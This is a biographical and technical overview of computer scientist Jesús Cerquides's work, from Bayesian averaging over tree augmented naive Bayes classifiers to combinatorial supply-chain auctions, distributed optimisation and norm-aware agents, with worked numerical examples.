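# Jesús Cerquides: career and research in artificial intelligence

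## Training and the doctorate on Bayesian classifiers, 1990 to 2005

Jesús Cerquides is a computer scientist at the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (IIIA-CSIC), on the campus of the Autonomous University of Barcelona. The institute is part of the Spanish National Research Council, Spain's main public research organisation. On his web page, he lists his interests as AI for participatory sciences and democracy, probabilistic graphical models, causal inference, machine learning in health, and quantum machine learning. His doctorate was on probabilistic graphical models.

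Cerquides studied computer science at the Technical University of Catalonia from 1990 to 1995 and won a national prize as the best computer science student in Spain that year. He stayed on for a doctorate in AI, from 1996 to 2003, under Ramon López de Mántaras of IIIA-CSIC. He had found a book by López de Mántaras in the faculty library as a fourth-year undergraduate, and two years later they were writing a paper together. One of their early results, in 1997, was a method for dividing continuous measurements into intervals. Its average accuracy on nine datasets was slightly better than that of the best existing method, but the difference was not statistically significant. From 2008 to 2011, Cerquides took a degree in mathematics at the Autonomous University of Barcelona and won the prize for the best student of his year.

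The philosophy of Cerquides's thesis came from a semester he spent at the University of Southern California in 1997, when the researcher Wei-Min Shen pointed him to the work of the physicist E. T. Jaynes. Cerquides wrote in *Improved Algorithms for Learning Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2005), the published form of the thesis, that Shen had "shed light in my dark way". Jaynes held that probability theory is an extension of logic. If degrees of plausibility are real numbers, agree with common sense and never contradict one another, they must follow the ordinary sum and product rules of probability. (The proof had a gap for finite domains, which later authors closed by adding a condition.) The practical advice for anyone building a learning program is to give possibilities equal probability when nothing favours one over another, and to use all the models when several could explain the data.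 Cerquides developed these ideas over several years, some of them in industry, and finished the thesis while teaching at the University of Barcelona.

### From naive Bayes to trees

A classifier is a program that assigns a case to one of several classes from its measured attributes: a patient to "healthy" or "sick" from blood tests, for instance. It learns from a dataset of cases whose class is already known. The probabilistic kind works through Bayes's rule:

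P(class | attributes) = P(class) × P(attributes | class) / P(attributes)

The denominator is the same for every class, so only the numerators matter. P(attributes | class) is hard to estimate. Ten attributes with five values each have nearly ten million combinations, and ordinary datasets contain too few cases to measure how often each one occurs.

A Bayesian network makes the problem manageable by representing the variables as a graph whose arrows show which probabilities depend directly on which variables. The probability of a whole case is then a product of terms, one for each variable given the variables that point to it. Naive Bayes is the simplest such network for classification. Its only arrows run from the class to each attribute, so P(attributes | class) is the product of the separate P(attribute | class) terms. This takes little computation and often works well, but it gives the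 wrong probabilities when attributes carry overlapping information. Suppose a record contains a patient's temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, and fever is four times as common among the sick as among the healthy. A fever should multiply the odds of sickness by 4, but naive Bayes counts it twice and multiplies them by 16.

Tree augmented naive Bayes (TAN) partly fixes this problem. Every attribute still depends on the class, but the attributes are also linked in a tree, so each one except the root depends on one other attribute as well. In the fever example, a link between the two readings removes the double counting. The standard way to learn a TAN, which Friedman, Geiger and Goldszmidt published in 1997, first measures how much information the attributes in each pair give about each other once the class is known. It then chooses the tree whose links have the largest total and estimates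 the probabilities from counts.

That procedure ends with one tree. When data are scarce, many trees may fit almost equally well, and a slightly different sample would have produced a different winner. Keeping only the winner amounts to giving it probability 1. Bayesian model averaging predicts instead with all candidate models at once, each weighted by its probability given the data:

P(case | data) = sum over all models of P(case | model) × P(model | data)

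The sum is hard to compute because it has so many terms. There are n^(n−2) possible trees on n attributes. That gives 3 trees for three attributes, 10^8 for ten, and about 8 × 10^52 for the 36 attributes of a chess dataset that Cerquides used. Each tree's probabilities can also be set in infinitely many ways. In his first attempt, in 1999, he averaged over only the ten best trees.

### The exact average

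The main result of the thesis eliminates the list. Cerquides and López de Mántaras presented it in *Tractable Bayesian Learning of Tree Augmented Naive Bayes Models* (2003) at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Washington. The result depends on starting from a kind of prior called "decomposable".

Such a prior has two parts. The first gives each pair of attributes a weight and makes the probability of a tree proportional to the product of the weights of its edges. The second is a set of Dirichlet distributions over the probabilities inside each tree, which act like imaginary cases counted before any real ones. The imaginary counts must be consistent, so that reversing an arrow between two attributes changes nothing. In the experiments, Cerquides gave every edge a weight of 1 and spread ten imaginary cases evenly over all combinations of values.

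Updating a prior of this kind with data gives a distribution of the same form. The program adds the real counts to the imaginary ones and multiplies the weight of each edge by a factor that compares the joint counts of its two attributes within each class with their separate counts. The factor is larger when the two attributes are associated.

The sum over trees can then be computed with the matrix tree theorem, a classical result about graphs. The theorem uses a square matrix with one row and one column per attribute. Each diagonal entry is the total weight of all edges that touch that attribute, and each off-diagonal entry is minus the weight of the edge between the two attributes. After the last row and column are deleted, the determinant of the remaining matrix equals the sum, over every possible tree, of the product of the tree's edge weights.

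Three attributes are enough to check this by hand. Let the edge 1–2 have weight 2, the edge 2–3 weight 1 and the edge 1–3 weight 3. There are three trees:

- edges 1–2 and 2–3, with weight 2 × 1 = 2
- edges 1–2 and 1–3, with weight 2 × 3 = 6
- edges 2–3 and 1–3, with weight 1 × 3 = 3

The weights add up to 11, which equals the determinant, (2 + 3)(2 + 1) − 2² = 15 − 4 = 11. Two of the trees contain the edge 1–2, so that edge has probability (2 + 6)/11 = 8/11. The best single tree has probability 6/11, so a method that kept only that tree would ignore the remaining 5/11 of the probability.

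Prediction takes one more determinant per class. Under any single tree, the probability of a new case in a given class is the naive Bayes product multiplied by one ratio per edge. Each ratio is how often the two values occur together in that class, divided by how often they would if they were independent. To average over all the trees, the program multiplies each edge weight by its ratio, computes the determinant again and divides it by the old one. If the values of attributes 1 and 2 occur together twice as often as they would if independent, and the other two ratios are 1, the weights become 4, 1 and 3. The determinant is then 7 × 5 − 4² = 19, and the averaged probability is 19/11 times the naive Bayes one. This matches the 8/11 probability of an edge between attributes 1 and 2, since the naive Bayes product doubles with probability 8/11 and stays the same with probability 3/11.

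Computing a determinant takes roughly n³ steps, about a thousand for ten attributes, whereas summing explicitly would involve a hundred million trees. The exact average can therefore be computed "in polynomial time".

Much of the method already existed in Meila and Jaakkola's *Tractable Bayesian Learning of Tree Belief Networks* (2000), which introduced decomposable priors for trees without a class variable and showed how to sum over the trees in closed form. While extending their work to TAN, Cerquides found two mistakes. Their factor for updating an edge used only the joint counts of its two attributes and omitted the terms for each attribute alone. This leaves a quantity in the formula that depends on the choice of root, so the closed-form sum over trees no longer works. They also treated one term in the prediction formula as the same for all trees, but it depends on the direction of the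 arrows. With two attributes, it is the count for the first attribute's value if the arrow runs from the first to the second, and the count for the second's if it runs the other way. The thesis gives corrected formulas with full proofs. In the journal version, *TAN Classifiers Based on Decomposable Distributions*, Cerquides and López de Mántaras call the errors "minor". That seems fair because the approach still works, although anyone who had programmed the original formulas would have got the wrong edge weights.

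### What the experiments found

Cerquides tested his classifiers on 17 datasets from the public repository at the University of California, Irvine. They ranged in size from 150 iris flowers to 48,842 census records, and others covered credit applications, glass fragments and congressional votes. He used ten-fold cross-validation, training on nine tenths of the cases, testing on the remaining tenth, and rotating until every tenth had been tested. He repeated the tests with half and with a tenth of the training data, because the choice of prior should matter most when data are scarce. Besides the error rate, he reported a log score, the sum over test cases of −log of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct class. Lower scores are better, and a confident mistake raises the score sharply.

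In the simplest test of Jaynes's advice, which used no trees, Cerquides gave every possible naive Bayes model equal prior probability and averaged over them. The average is an ordinary naive Bayes classifier with adjusted counts. In the standard version, a value that never occurs with a class in the training data gets probability zero, which makes the whole product zero. In the averaged version, a value with no occurrences among 20 cases gets probability 1/25 if the attribute has five possible values. Error rates barely changed overall, but the probabilities improved. With a tenth of the data, the averaged version's log score was significantly better than that of standard naive Bayes on 16 datasets and worse on one. Compared with a Bayesian version by Kontkanen and colleagues, it was better on 14 datasets and worse on three, but with all the data each version was better on seven. On soybean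 diseases with all the data, the averaged version made 9.9% errors and the standard version 5.2%.

With trees, the exact method needed more precision than standard computer arithmetic provides. For a dataset of 1,500 cases, the edge factors can be as small as 10^−200, and one edge's factor can be 10^20 times another's. Ordinary floating-point numbers carry only about 16 digits, so rounding errors make the computed determinant too inaccurate to use. Cerquides used an arbitrary-precision arithmetic library, which gave correct answers but was slow, especially on larger datasets. Four of the 17 datasets have no results for the exact method.

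Cerquides solved this by rescaling the factors. The program takes their logarithms and, where the range is too wide, shrinks it linearly until all factors lie between 10^−5 and 1. This keeps the order of the edges but reduces extreme differences between them. He named the result "structure stubborn" because it takes more evidence to settle on a particular tree.

He also built MAPTAN, a classifier that needs less computation. It again uses a single tree, the most probable one under the decomposable prior. This tree has the largest product of weights and therefore the largest sum of log weights, and fast algorithms for finding the tree with the largest sum have existed for decades. In the three-attribute example, it is the tree with weight 6. A variant, MAPTAN+BMA, averages over a chosen number of the most probable trees.

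The table gives percentage error rates for seven of the datasets, using all the training data. "Softened TAN", the main competing method, is the 1997 method with adjusted counts.

| Dataset | Cases | Standard naive Bayes | Softened TAN | Exact average | Squeezed average | MAPTAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 48,842 | 18.5 | 16.5 | – | 16.3 | 16.4 |
| Letter images | 20,000 | 24.9 | 12.7 | – | 9.7 | 11.5 |
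| Chess endgames | 3,196 | 12.2 | 7.9 | 7.7 | 9.5 | 7.7 |
| Breast cancer | 699 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 | 4.8 |
| Soybean diseases | 683 | 5.2 | 6.0 | – | 5.4 | 5.5 |
| Congress votes | 435 | 9.7 | 6.3 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| Glass types | 214 | 15.9 | 26.6 | 18.4 | 13.8 | 18.5 |

With a tenth of the data, the squeezed average made significantly fewer errors than softened TAN on 11 of the 17 datasets. It did so on 12 with half the data and on 8 with all of it, and each time it made significantly more errors on three. The gap in log score could be very large. On a dataset of primary tumours with 22 classes, softened TAN scored about 75,900 with a tenth of the data and the squeezed average scored 59, which means that softened TAN gave some correct classes a probability of practically zero.

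More surprisingly, the approximation also beat the exact method it was meant to imitate. Its log scores were significantly better on 10 or 11 datasets, depending on the amount of data, and worse on at most one. Cerquides guessed that the exact average is optimal only if a TAN generated the data, which is seldom true of real data. He suspected that the exact method therefore gives too much weight to the most probable trees, and that the squeezing happens to correct for this. He left testing this idea for later.

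MAPTAN made significantly fewer errors than softened TAN on 12, 11 and 7 datasets and significantly more on 4, 2 and 2. Their log scores were about even. Averaging over several probable trees improved the log score on at least 12 datasets and never made it significantly worse. The squeezed average was still more accurate than either, but its classification time grows with the cube of the number of attributes, while MAPTAN's grows linearly.

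Cerquides called the squeezed average the most accurate classifier he knew of whose learning time grows linearly with the number of cases. The tree experiments compared it only with other versions of TAN, so they can't support a claim that broad. The thesis gives results for naive Bayes in a separate chapter. Compared with those results, the squeezed average had a lower error rate on 14 of the 17 datasets with full data, while naive Bayes did better on breast cancer, heart disease and soybeans. In the journal article, the new classifiers also predicted better than earlier TAN methods on artificially generated data.

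Greater accuracy also made predictions harder to explain. Another chapter of the thesis describes a classifier designed to produce readable explanations. It divides the probability of a class given some fact by the probability of the class without it, and turns the quotient into one of seven phrases, from "much less" to "much more" likely. A user can then read that a flower's long, wide petals made one species much more likely. A prediction averaged over 10^8 trees cannot be explained so briefly, and Cerquides listed explaining averaged predictions among the open problems.

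Simpler methods were more widely used in practice. Bielza, in *Discrete Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2014), found that most available software offered only naive Bayes and TAN, and the *TAN* documentation for Weka, a widely used machine-learning toolkit, cites the 1997 method. Averaging did become popular in a form that needs less computation. *Learning Complex Conditional Probabilities from Data* describes a family of classifiers, of which Averaged One-Dependence Estimators is the best known, that average over a class of models after a single pass through the data. In each model used by Averaged One-Dependence Estimators, all the attributes depend on the class and on one shared attribute, so n attributes give at most n models, few enough to add up one by one.

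## University posts, the move to CSIC, and auctions among agents

Cerquides did part of his doctoral work in Switzerland, where he worked at Ubilab, the research laboratory of the bank UBS. In his thesis acknowledgements, he wrote that he learnt a lot about programming there from two colleagues, Dirk Riehle and Hans Wegener. A short biography from the Barcelona School of Economics, *Jesus Cerquides*, gives his rank at the bank as associate director. It also lists him as a former chief technology officer and board member of Intelligent Software Components (iSOCO). The company came out of IIIA-CSIC in 1999 to sell AI software components and was CSIC's first spin-off, according to R+D CSIC's *Knowledge-based companies to cross the Valley of Death*.

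Cerquides was in the department of applied mathematics and analysis at the University of Barcelona when he defended his thesis, and he was still there in 2007. He used about ten times as much computing there as he had said he would. *Jesús Cerquides Bueno*, a profile from Pablo de Olavide University in Seville, lists him as a researcher there in 2008 and 2009. BSE's biography describes him as an assistant professor at both universities.

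Spain's science ministry then appointed him a tenured scientist at IIIA-CSIC, a permanent civil-service post. The order, Boletín Oficial del Estado's *Orden CIN/519/2010, de 18 de febrero* (2010), ranks him 29th by score among the 47 successful candidates, who came from all of CSIC's fields, including history and nanotechnology. At the time, he was about halfway through his mathematics degree. His title is now Scientific Researcher, according to IIIA-CSIC's *Staff & Students*.

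### Bidding on production steps

Cerquides worked with people at IIIA-CSIC long before he joined it. His main collaborator there was Juan Antonio Rodríguez-Aguilar, whom he thanked in his thesis for "listening and helping all the way through". Rodríguez-Aguilar, who later turned to AI and human values, works on multi-agent systems. A multi-agent system is a set of programs or people that each decide for themselves and affect one another, such as the bidders in an auction or the firms in a supply chain. Nobody can tell every agent what to do, so the designer looks for rules under which their separate decisions produce a good overall result. IIIA-CSIC has a department for such systems, and its research subjects include negotiation, organisation, trust and optimisation.

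An auction is one such set of rules. In a combinatorial auction, people can bid on bundles of goods. Someone who wants a pair of shoes can bid for the pair, without the risk of winning only one shoe in separate auctions. *Bidding Languages and Winner Determination for Mixed Multi-unit Combinatorial Auctions* (2007) extended the idea to production. A company that needs cars could buy them finished, or buy parts and pay someone to assemble them, and the cheapest plan might combine offers from many suppliers. Cerquides wrote the paper with Ulle Endriss of the University of Amsterdam and Andrea Giovannucci and Rodríguez-Aguilar of IIIA-CSIC.

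Giovannucci, Rodríguez-Aguilar and Cerquides had already designed an auction in 2005 that accounted for the auctioneer's own ability to turn some goods into others. In the 2007 version, bidders could sell such conversions as a service. Walsh and Wellman had proposed an auction for forming supply chains in 2003, but each bidder could offer only one production step, and the steps could not form a loop.

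The basic unit of the new auction is a transformation, written (I, O), in which the bidder needs the goods I and delivers the goods O after receiving them. An ordinary offer to sell has nothing in I, and an offer to buy has nothing in O. An atomic bid is a bundle of transformations with a single price, which is positive if the bidder would pay and negative if the bidder wants payment. In one example, a baker who has to borrow an oven asks for 20 rupees to turn dough into a cake. The oven appears in both I and O because the baker gives it back.

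Bidders can combine atomic bids with four operators:

- X XOR Y: the auctioneer may accept at most one of the two.
- X OR Y: the auctioneer may accept either or both.
- X AND Y: the auctioneer must accept both or neither.
- X IMPLIES Y: an auctioneer who accepts X must also accept Y.

A buyer can use these operators to offer 25 rupees each for up to 50 units and 20 rupees each for up to 100 more. IMPLIES makes the purchase of the cheaper units depend on the purchase of the first 50. The auctioneer's software only has to handle XOR, because bids that use the other operators can be rewritten without them. X OR Y means the same as X XOR Y XOR (X AND Y), and X IMPLIES Y means the same as (X AND Y) XOR Y. AND merges two atomic bids into one by pooling their transformations and adding their prices. Every bid therefore becomes a list of alternatives, and the auctioneer accepts at most one of them.

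Cerquides and colleagues proved that such lists can express any set of preferences that puts prices on a finite number of finite bundles, and no others. But the lists can be very long. Ten different offers joined by OR become 1,023 alternatives, one for each way of accepting at least one of them. To avoid this, they suggested building the other operators directly into the software.

### Choosing the winners

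As an illustration, suppose an auctioneer owns nothing and wants one cake. There are three bidders:

| Bidder | Needs | Delivers | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cake seller | nothing | cake | −12 |
| Dough seller | nothing | dough | −5 |
| Baker | dough | cake | −4 |

The auctioneer looks for the valid plan with the highest total price. Buying the finished cake gives −12, and buying dough and paying the baker gives −9. The second plan saves 3, but it works only if the dough arrives before the baker starts. A solution is therefore a sequence of transformations, and the auctioneer must have enough of each good at every step. If M(m, g) is the stock of good g after step m, the rules are:

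M(m, g) = M(m − 1, g) + amount delivered at step m − amount needed at step m

M(m − 1, g) ≥ amount needed at step m

In the example, the stock of dough goes from 0 to 1 when the seller delivers and back to 0 when the baker uses it. The reverse order breaks the second rule because the baker would need one unit of dough when the stock is 0.

Checking that total supply covers total use and sorting out the order later would have worked for the cake, but it fails when production runs in a loop. Suppose one bidder turns *a* into *b*, and another turns *b* into *a* and *c*. Going by the totals, the auctioneer can get *c* without supplying any goods. In reality, neither bidder can start until somebody supplies an *a* or a *b*. Combinatorial exchanges, a type of auction that does not account for sequence, would accept this pair of bids. Borrowed tools cause the same problem. The baker's oven cancels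 out in the totals, so a check on totals alone would approve a plan in which nobody owns an oven.

Cerquides and colleagues wrote the choice of winners as an integer program, an optimisation problem in which the unknowns are whole numbers. For each transformation and each position in the sequence, a variable is 1 if that transformation occupies that position and 0 otherwise. Each position can hold at most one transformation, no transformation can appear twice, and the sequence can have no gaps. If the sequence includes one transformation from an atomic bid, it must include all the others from that bid, and the auctioneer can accept at most one of each bidder's alternatives. The remaining constraints are the stock rules and the requirement that the auctioneer ends up with the goods it wanted. The cake auction has three transformations and three possible positions, so it needs nine of these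 variables, while an auction with 200 transformations and as many positions needs 40,000.

The problem is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check a proposed sequence, but the time needed to find the best one can grow exponentially. Ordinary combinatorial auctions are already NP-complete, so adding transformations makes the program much bigger but does not move the problem into a harder class.

Bidders may also exaggerate their costs. A payment rule from economics, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, removes the incentive to do so, and Cerquides and colleagues pointed out that this remains true when people bid on transformations. Each winner receives the price they asked for plus the amount by which their bid improves the overall result. This can be expensive in a supply chain. Without the baker, the cake would cost 12 instead of 9, so the baker receives 4 + 3 = 7. Similarly, the dough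 seller receives 5 + 3 = 8. The auctioneer pays 15 for a cake that another bidder offered for 12, because each winner gets credit for the whole saving. The auctioneer must also solve the auction again for each winner, leaving that winner out, which is a serious drawback if solving it once is already slow.

### How long the computation takes

The first timing experiment used artificial auctions because there were no real ones to learn from. In *Towards a Realistic Bid Generator for Mixed Multi-Unit Combinatorial Auctions*, Vinyals, Giovannucci and colleagues, including Cerquides and Rodríguez-Aguilar, argued that completely random bids would make the problem unrealistically easy, because most transformations would be obvious bargains or hopelessly overpriced. Their generator bases the price of a transformation on the difference between the value of its outputs and the cost of its inputs. If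 the parts of a car engine cost $850 and the engine sells for $1,000, assembly is worth at most $150. Prices vary a little between bidders, and unusually large quantities get a discount.

The experiment covered auctions with 40, 80, 120, 160 and 200 transformations. Each atomic bid contained one or two transformations, and each bidder offered one or two alternatives, which gave four kinds of auction. Vinyals and colleagues generated 50 auctions for each setting and ran CPLEX, a commercial solver, for up to an hour on each. They reported the median time over the auctions that had a solution.

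Solving time grew exponentially with the number of transformations in all four kinds. Auctions that gave each bidder two alternatives took longer to solve than those with no alternatives or bundles, even though the alternatives halve the maximum length of the sequence, from 200 steps to 100 in the largest auctions, and so halve the number of position variables. Bundling transformations in pairs also slowed the solver, though by less. With both features together, the solver could be much faster. The authors guessed that the two kinds of constraint together rule out enough sequences to make up for the extra work of handling them, and they called for more research.

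The test markets were also small, with four types of good. In the paper's engine example, a single cylinder involves five: the line, the ring, the head, the screws and the cylinder itself. Because the method slows down exponentially even in such small markets, it is far from able to handle a car maker's supply chain.

Giovannucci, Rodríguez-Aguilar and colleagues (2007) presented a better formulation in *Mixed Multi-unit Combinatorial Auctions for Supply Chain Management*. They described auctions as Petri nets, which are diagrams of processes that use up some things and produce others. Using known results about these nets, they reduced the number of variables for many auctions from quadratic to linear in the number of transformations. For example, when production contains no loops and total supply covers total use, a workable order always exists, because the transformations that make ingredients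 can go first. The program only has to choose the transformations and can sort them afterwards. For 200 transformations, it needs about 200 variables instead of 40,000.

Even so, Giovannucci and colleagues wrote that problems with many transformations were "far beyond current computational resources". They proposed fast methods that find a good, though not necessarily optimal, solution, and exact methods that use the structure of the supply chain. Bidders also could not express deadlines, and the group still regarded strategic bidding as an open question. The next year, the group returned to computing time in *Computationally-efficient winner determination for mixed multi-unit combinatorial auctions* (Giovannucci, Vinyals and colleagues, 2008).

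### From an auctioneer to messages between agents

Cerquides also worked on distributed constraint optimisation, in which agents settle a joint choice among themselves, without an auctioneer who collects every bid and solves the whole problem centrally. Each agent controls some of the choices, and costs depend on how its choices fit with those of neighbouring agents. The agents exchange messages with their neighbours to find the combination with the lowest total cost, and none of them needs to know all the costs.

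*Divide-and-coordinate*, which is listed among his 2010 papers at UPO, belongs to this line of work. The method divides a problem into pieces that agents can solve on their own, then adjusts the pieces until the answers agree. Suppose, for example, that a dough maker and a baker have to agree on a delivery time. Morning delivery costs the dough maker 2 and the baker 6, while afternoon delivery costs them 5 and 1. The afternoon has the lower total cost, 6 against 8, but neither of them knows the other's costs.

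At first, the dough maker chooses the morning and the baker chooses the afternoon. They tell each other their choices and, because they disagree, start moving some of the cost of morning delivery from the baker's calculation to the dough maker's. Once they have moved 4, the morning costs the dough maker 6 and the baker 2. The total for the morning is still 8, so the adjustment has not changed which time is best. But both now prefer the afternoon, which costs the dough maker 5 and the baker 1, so they have found the cheapest joint choice without either seeing the whole problem.

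The separate calculations are useful even before the agents agree. At the start, the lowest costs were 2 and 1, so no joint choice could cost less than 3. If the agents had stopped there and settled on the afternoon at a cost of 6, they would have known that this was at most twice the best possible cost. In larger problems the agents may never agree completely, but they can use a limit like this to see how much they could still gain.

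The research moved in this direction over several years. Rodríguez-Aguilar lists his students' theses in *Juan A. Rodríguez-Aguilar*. They include Giovannucci's 2008 thesis on making mixed auctions computationally manageable and Meritxell Vinyals's 2011 thesis on distributed constraint optimisation. Cerquides wrote papers with both students. Two more theses followed in 2014, one on larger distributed problems and one on forming supply chains without a central auctioneer.

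Distributed optimisation usually assumes that the agents share a goal and report their costs honestly. In the delivery example, the dough maker could claim that the afternoon costs it 8 instead of 5. The total for the afternoon would then appear to be 9, so the two would choose the morning. This would lower the dough maker's cost by 3 and raise the baker's from 1 to 6.

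## Norm-aware agents and the institute's work on human values

The usual way to deter cheats like the dough maker is to forbid the cheating and fine anyone caught at it. A rule that obliges, permits or forbids an action is called a norm, and it often carries a penalty. Agents that decide for themselves may still break it, so the designer needs to predict their choices. *Design and evaluation of norm-aware agents based on Normative Markov Decision Processes* (2016), by Fagundes, Ossowski, Cerquides and IIIA-CSIC's Pablo Noriega, models how such agents decide.

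### When breaking a norm pays

A Markov decision process describes a series of choices with uncertain results. It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions open to the agent, the probability T(s, a, s′) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward R(s) for being in each state. The next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier history. A policy specifies what to do in every state, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. Later rewards usually count a little less, by a factor γ for each step. The value of a state under the best policy is then

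V(s) = R(s) + γ × (the highest value, over all actions a, of the sum over s′ of T(s, a, s′) × V(s′))

A program can start from a guess for V and apply the equation again and again until the numbers stop changing.

A *normative* Markov decision process adds a set of norms and the probability that the authority detects a violation of each one. Fagundes and his co-authors represented obligations and prohibitions as penalties attached to states and as conditions on which states the agent can reach. For a selfish agent, a penalty lowers the average reward of a forbidden state:

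average reward = R(s) − sum over broken norms of (probability of detection × penalty)

Suppose an agent gains 10 by breaking a norm and 3 by obeying it, and the fine for breaking it is 20. With a 30% chance of detection, breaking the norm is worth 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 4 on average, so the agent breaks it. At 40% it is worth only 2, so the agent obeys. The two choices are worth the same when the chance of detection is 35%.

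Punishment can also affect what the agent can do next, so the model covers a series of decisions. If a caught agent also loses a later job worth 5, breaking the norm at a 30% risk of being caught is worth 10 − 0.3 × 25 = 2.5, and the agent obeys after all.

The 2016 paper compares a self-interested agent, which makes this calculation, with a norm-compliant one, which always obeys. In the first example, the compliant agent earns 3 whatever the chance of detection. The self-interested agent averages 4 when that chance is 30%, so an agent loses 1 by obeying. At 40%, it loses nothing. Fagundes and colleagues varied the chance of detection and the penalties in a simulated environment, and showed how to use the two agents to measure how much an agent loses by obeying and how much norms complicate its planning.

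Fagundes and Ossowski had been working on this approach since at least 2010, at first without Cerquides. In *Reasoning about Norm Compliance with Rational Agents*, they and Holger Billhardt had the agent copy its decision problem once for each norm it considered breaking. If the authority detects a forbidden action, the agent moves into the copy, where the punishment has taken effect. Otherwise, it continues in the original. An agent that considers breaking five norms must plan for six times as many states. An agent that doesn't intend to break a norm only has to delete the forbidden actions from its options, which takes less computation.

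Two papers from 2014, also without Cerquides, examine imperfect enforcement. In *Analyzing the tradeoff between efficiency and cost of norm enforcement*, Fagundes, Ossowski and Meneguzzi simulated ten agents travelling along lanes that each had a compulsory direction. The authority fined the violators it detected and turned them round. Its monitoring costs rose exponentially with the chance of detection, which the experiment varied from 1% to 13%. Fines covered these costs up to a detection chance of about 9%, and profit was highest at 3%. At that level, however, many agents might travel the wrong way, so an authority that keeps the fines has a financial reason to tolerate violations.

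Agents can also misjudge the chance of detection. Meneguzzi, Logan and Fagundes (2014), in *Norm Monitoring with Asymmetric Information*, used a small grid with one no-parking cell, where an agent that stopped gained 0.5 if the authority missed it and lost 1 if not. Stopping there brings an average gain when the chance of detection is below a third. An agent that assumes a chance of 10% expects to gain 0.35, but if the true chance is 50% it loses 0.25 on average, and it can tell from the unexpected fines that its estimate was wrong. An agent that overestimates the chance gets no such correction. The authority could exploit this by watching newcomers closely and relaxing once they have learnt to behave.

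A self-interested agent of this kind obeys a norm only when the penalty makes obeying the better option for it. If the gains, fines and odds were equal, it would treat a ban on poisoning a river the same as a ban on helping a neighbour, because its calculation doesn't include whether a norm is good. *Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web* (2022) classes agents that weigh whether to comply as norm-aware. Value-aware agents can also help create and revise norms by reasoning about the values each norm supports.

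### Choosing norms by the values they promote

Several of Cerquides's colleagues worked on which norms a society should have. They judge norms by value alignment, which is how far behaviour, or the norms that govern it, promotes given human values. Between 2018 and 2023, Marc Serramia, Maite López-Sánchez, Rodríguez-Aguilar (Cerquides's partner in the auction work) and others developed a method for choosing the best norms from a list of candidates. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025) lists seven authors for their 2018 paper, *Moral values in norm decision making*, and Cerquides is not among them.

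In the later version of the method, the user gives each action two scores for each value. One, from −1 to 1, is for how praiseworthy it is to perform the action, and the other is for how praiseworthy it is to skip it. An obligation promotes the value by half the difference between the two scores. A prohibition has the opposite effect, and a permission has a chosen fraction of the obligation's effect. Each value has a weight that depends on its rank. The program calculates a norm's alignment score by multiplying the norm's effect on each value by that value's weight and adding up the results.

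In the group's example, agents find litter in their way. Civility ranks first, with weight 2, and timeliness second, with weight 1. The last column of the table reverses the weights.

| Norm | Effect on civility | Effect on timeliness | Score, civility first | Score, timeliness first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must clean up litter in the way | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.3 | −0.6 |
| Must clean up all litter in sight | 0.5 | −1 | 0 | −1.5 |
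| May kick litter aside | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

Only one of these norms can apply, since the others would contradict it or make it redundant. The norm chosen is the duty to clean up litter in the way, but if timeliness ranked first, agents would be free to kick the litter aside. For longer lists, an integer program like those in the auction work finds the combination of norms with the highest total score and no contradictions or redundancies.

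Serramia and colleagues also applied the method to survey answers from the 2017 European Values Study. The two values were religion and permissiveness, and the candidate norms permitted or prohibited adoption by same-sex couples and divorce. The program selected norms permitting both in Sweden and the Czech Republic and prohibiting both in Albania. Religious Czechs judged such adoptions negatively, but the non-religious majority outweighed them.

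In the Albanian result, "value-aligned" means only that the norms match respondents' survey answers. That does not make a ban on adoption just, and the couples it would affect count only as part of an average. The group acknowledged that its approach is utilitarian and assumes that the society's values and the candidate norms are already known.

Montes and Sierra (2021), in *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems*, took a different approach. Nieves Montes and Carles Sierra, both of IIIA-CSIC, fixed the types of norm in advance and had a program look for the best numbers to put in them, such as tax rates and fines. This is a form of norm synthesis, which means computing norms that bring about a desired result. The aim is to find

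N* = the norms N with the highest Algn(N, V)

where Algn(N, V) is the alignment of the norms with the values V, from −1 to 1, estimated by simulating a society that lives under them.

Their simulated society has 200 agents in five wealth groups of 40. The agents pay tax, and the state invests the money at a 5% return and shares out the proceeds. Ten agents always try to evade tax, and those who are caught pay what they owe plus a surcharge. The program could adjust 12 numbers: a tax rate and a share of the proceeds for each group, the chance of catching an evader (at most 50%) and the surcharge. It used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines the best solutions found so far, and tested each candidate set of numbers on 500 simulated runs of ten rounds.

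Montes and Sierra measured equality as 1 minus twice the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone is equally rich. They measured fairness as twice the share of evaders who end up in the poorest group, minus 1. The program optimised the norms for each value separately.

| | Norms optimised for equality | Norms optimised for fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Tax rates, poorest to richest group (%) | 20, 29, 26, 35, 27 | 1, 30, 37, 72, 66 |
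| Shares of the proceeds, poorest to richest group (%) | 20, 22, 19, 26, 13 | 2, 23, 42, 24, 9 |
| Chance of catching an evader | 44% | 45% |
| Surcharge on evaded tax | 61% | 56% |
| Equality score | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Fairness score | −0.28 | 0.93 |

An equality score of 0.95 means a Gini index of 0.025, but under those norms only 36% of evaders ended up in the poorest group. To see which norms mattered most, Montes and Sierra used the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing the credit for a joint result. It averages how much each norm adds to the score across every possible combination of the others. Collecting tax accounted for 0.50 of the improvement in equality, and the other three norms together for 0.12.

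The fairness norms are harder to defend. They reached 0.93 largely by taking money from the richer groups, where undetected evaders end up, and this also made many honest citizens poorer. The formula measures only which groups the evaders end up in, so it gives a high score to an outcome that few people would call fair.

The agents also don't decide whether to comply, and the model in Cerquides's paper would make a difference here. Under the equality norms, an evader has a 0.44 probability of paying 1.61 times the tax, so on average it pays about 71% of what is due. Under the fairness norms, it pays about 70%. A self-interested agent that considered only its own payment would therefore evade tax under either system, and all 200 agents might do so instead of ten. Montes and Sierra left out such reasoning but noted that their method could include it.

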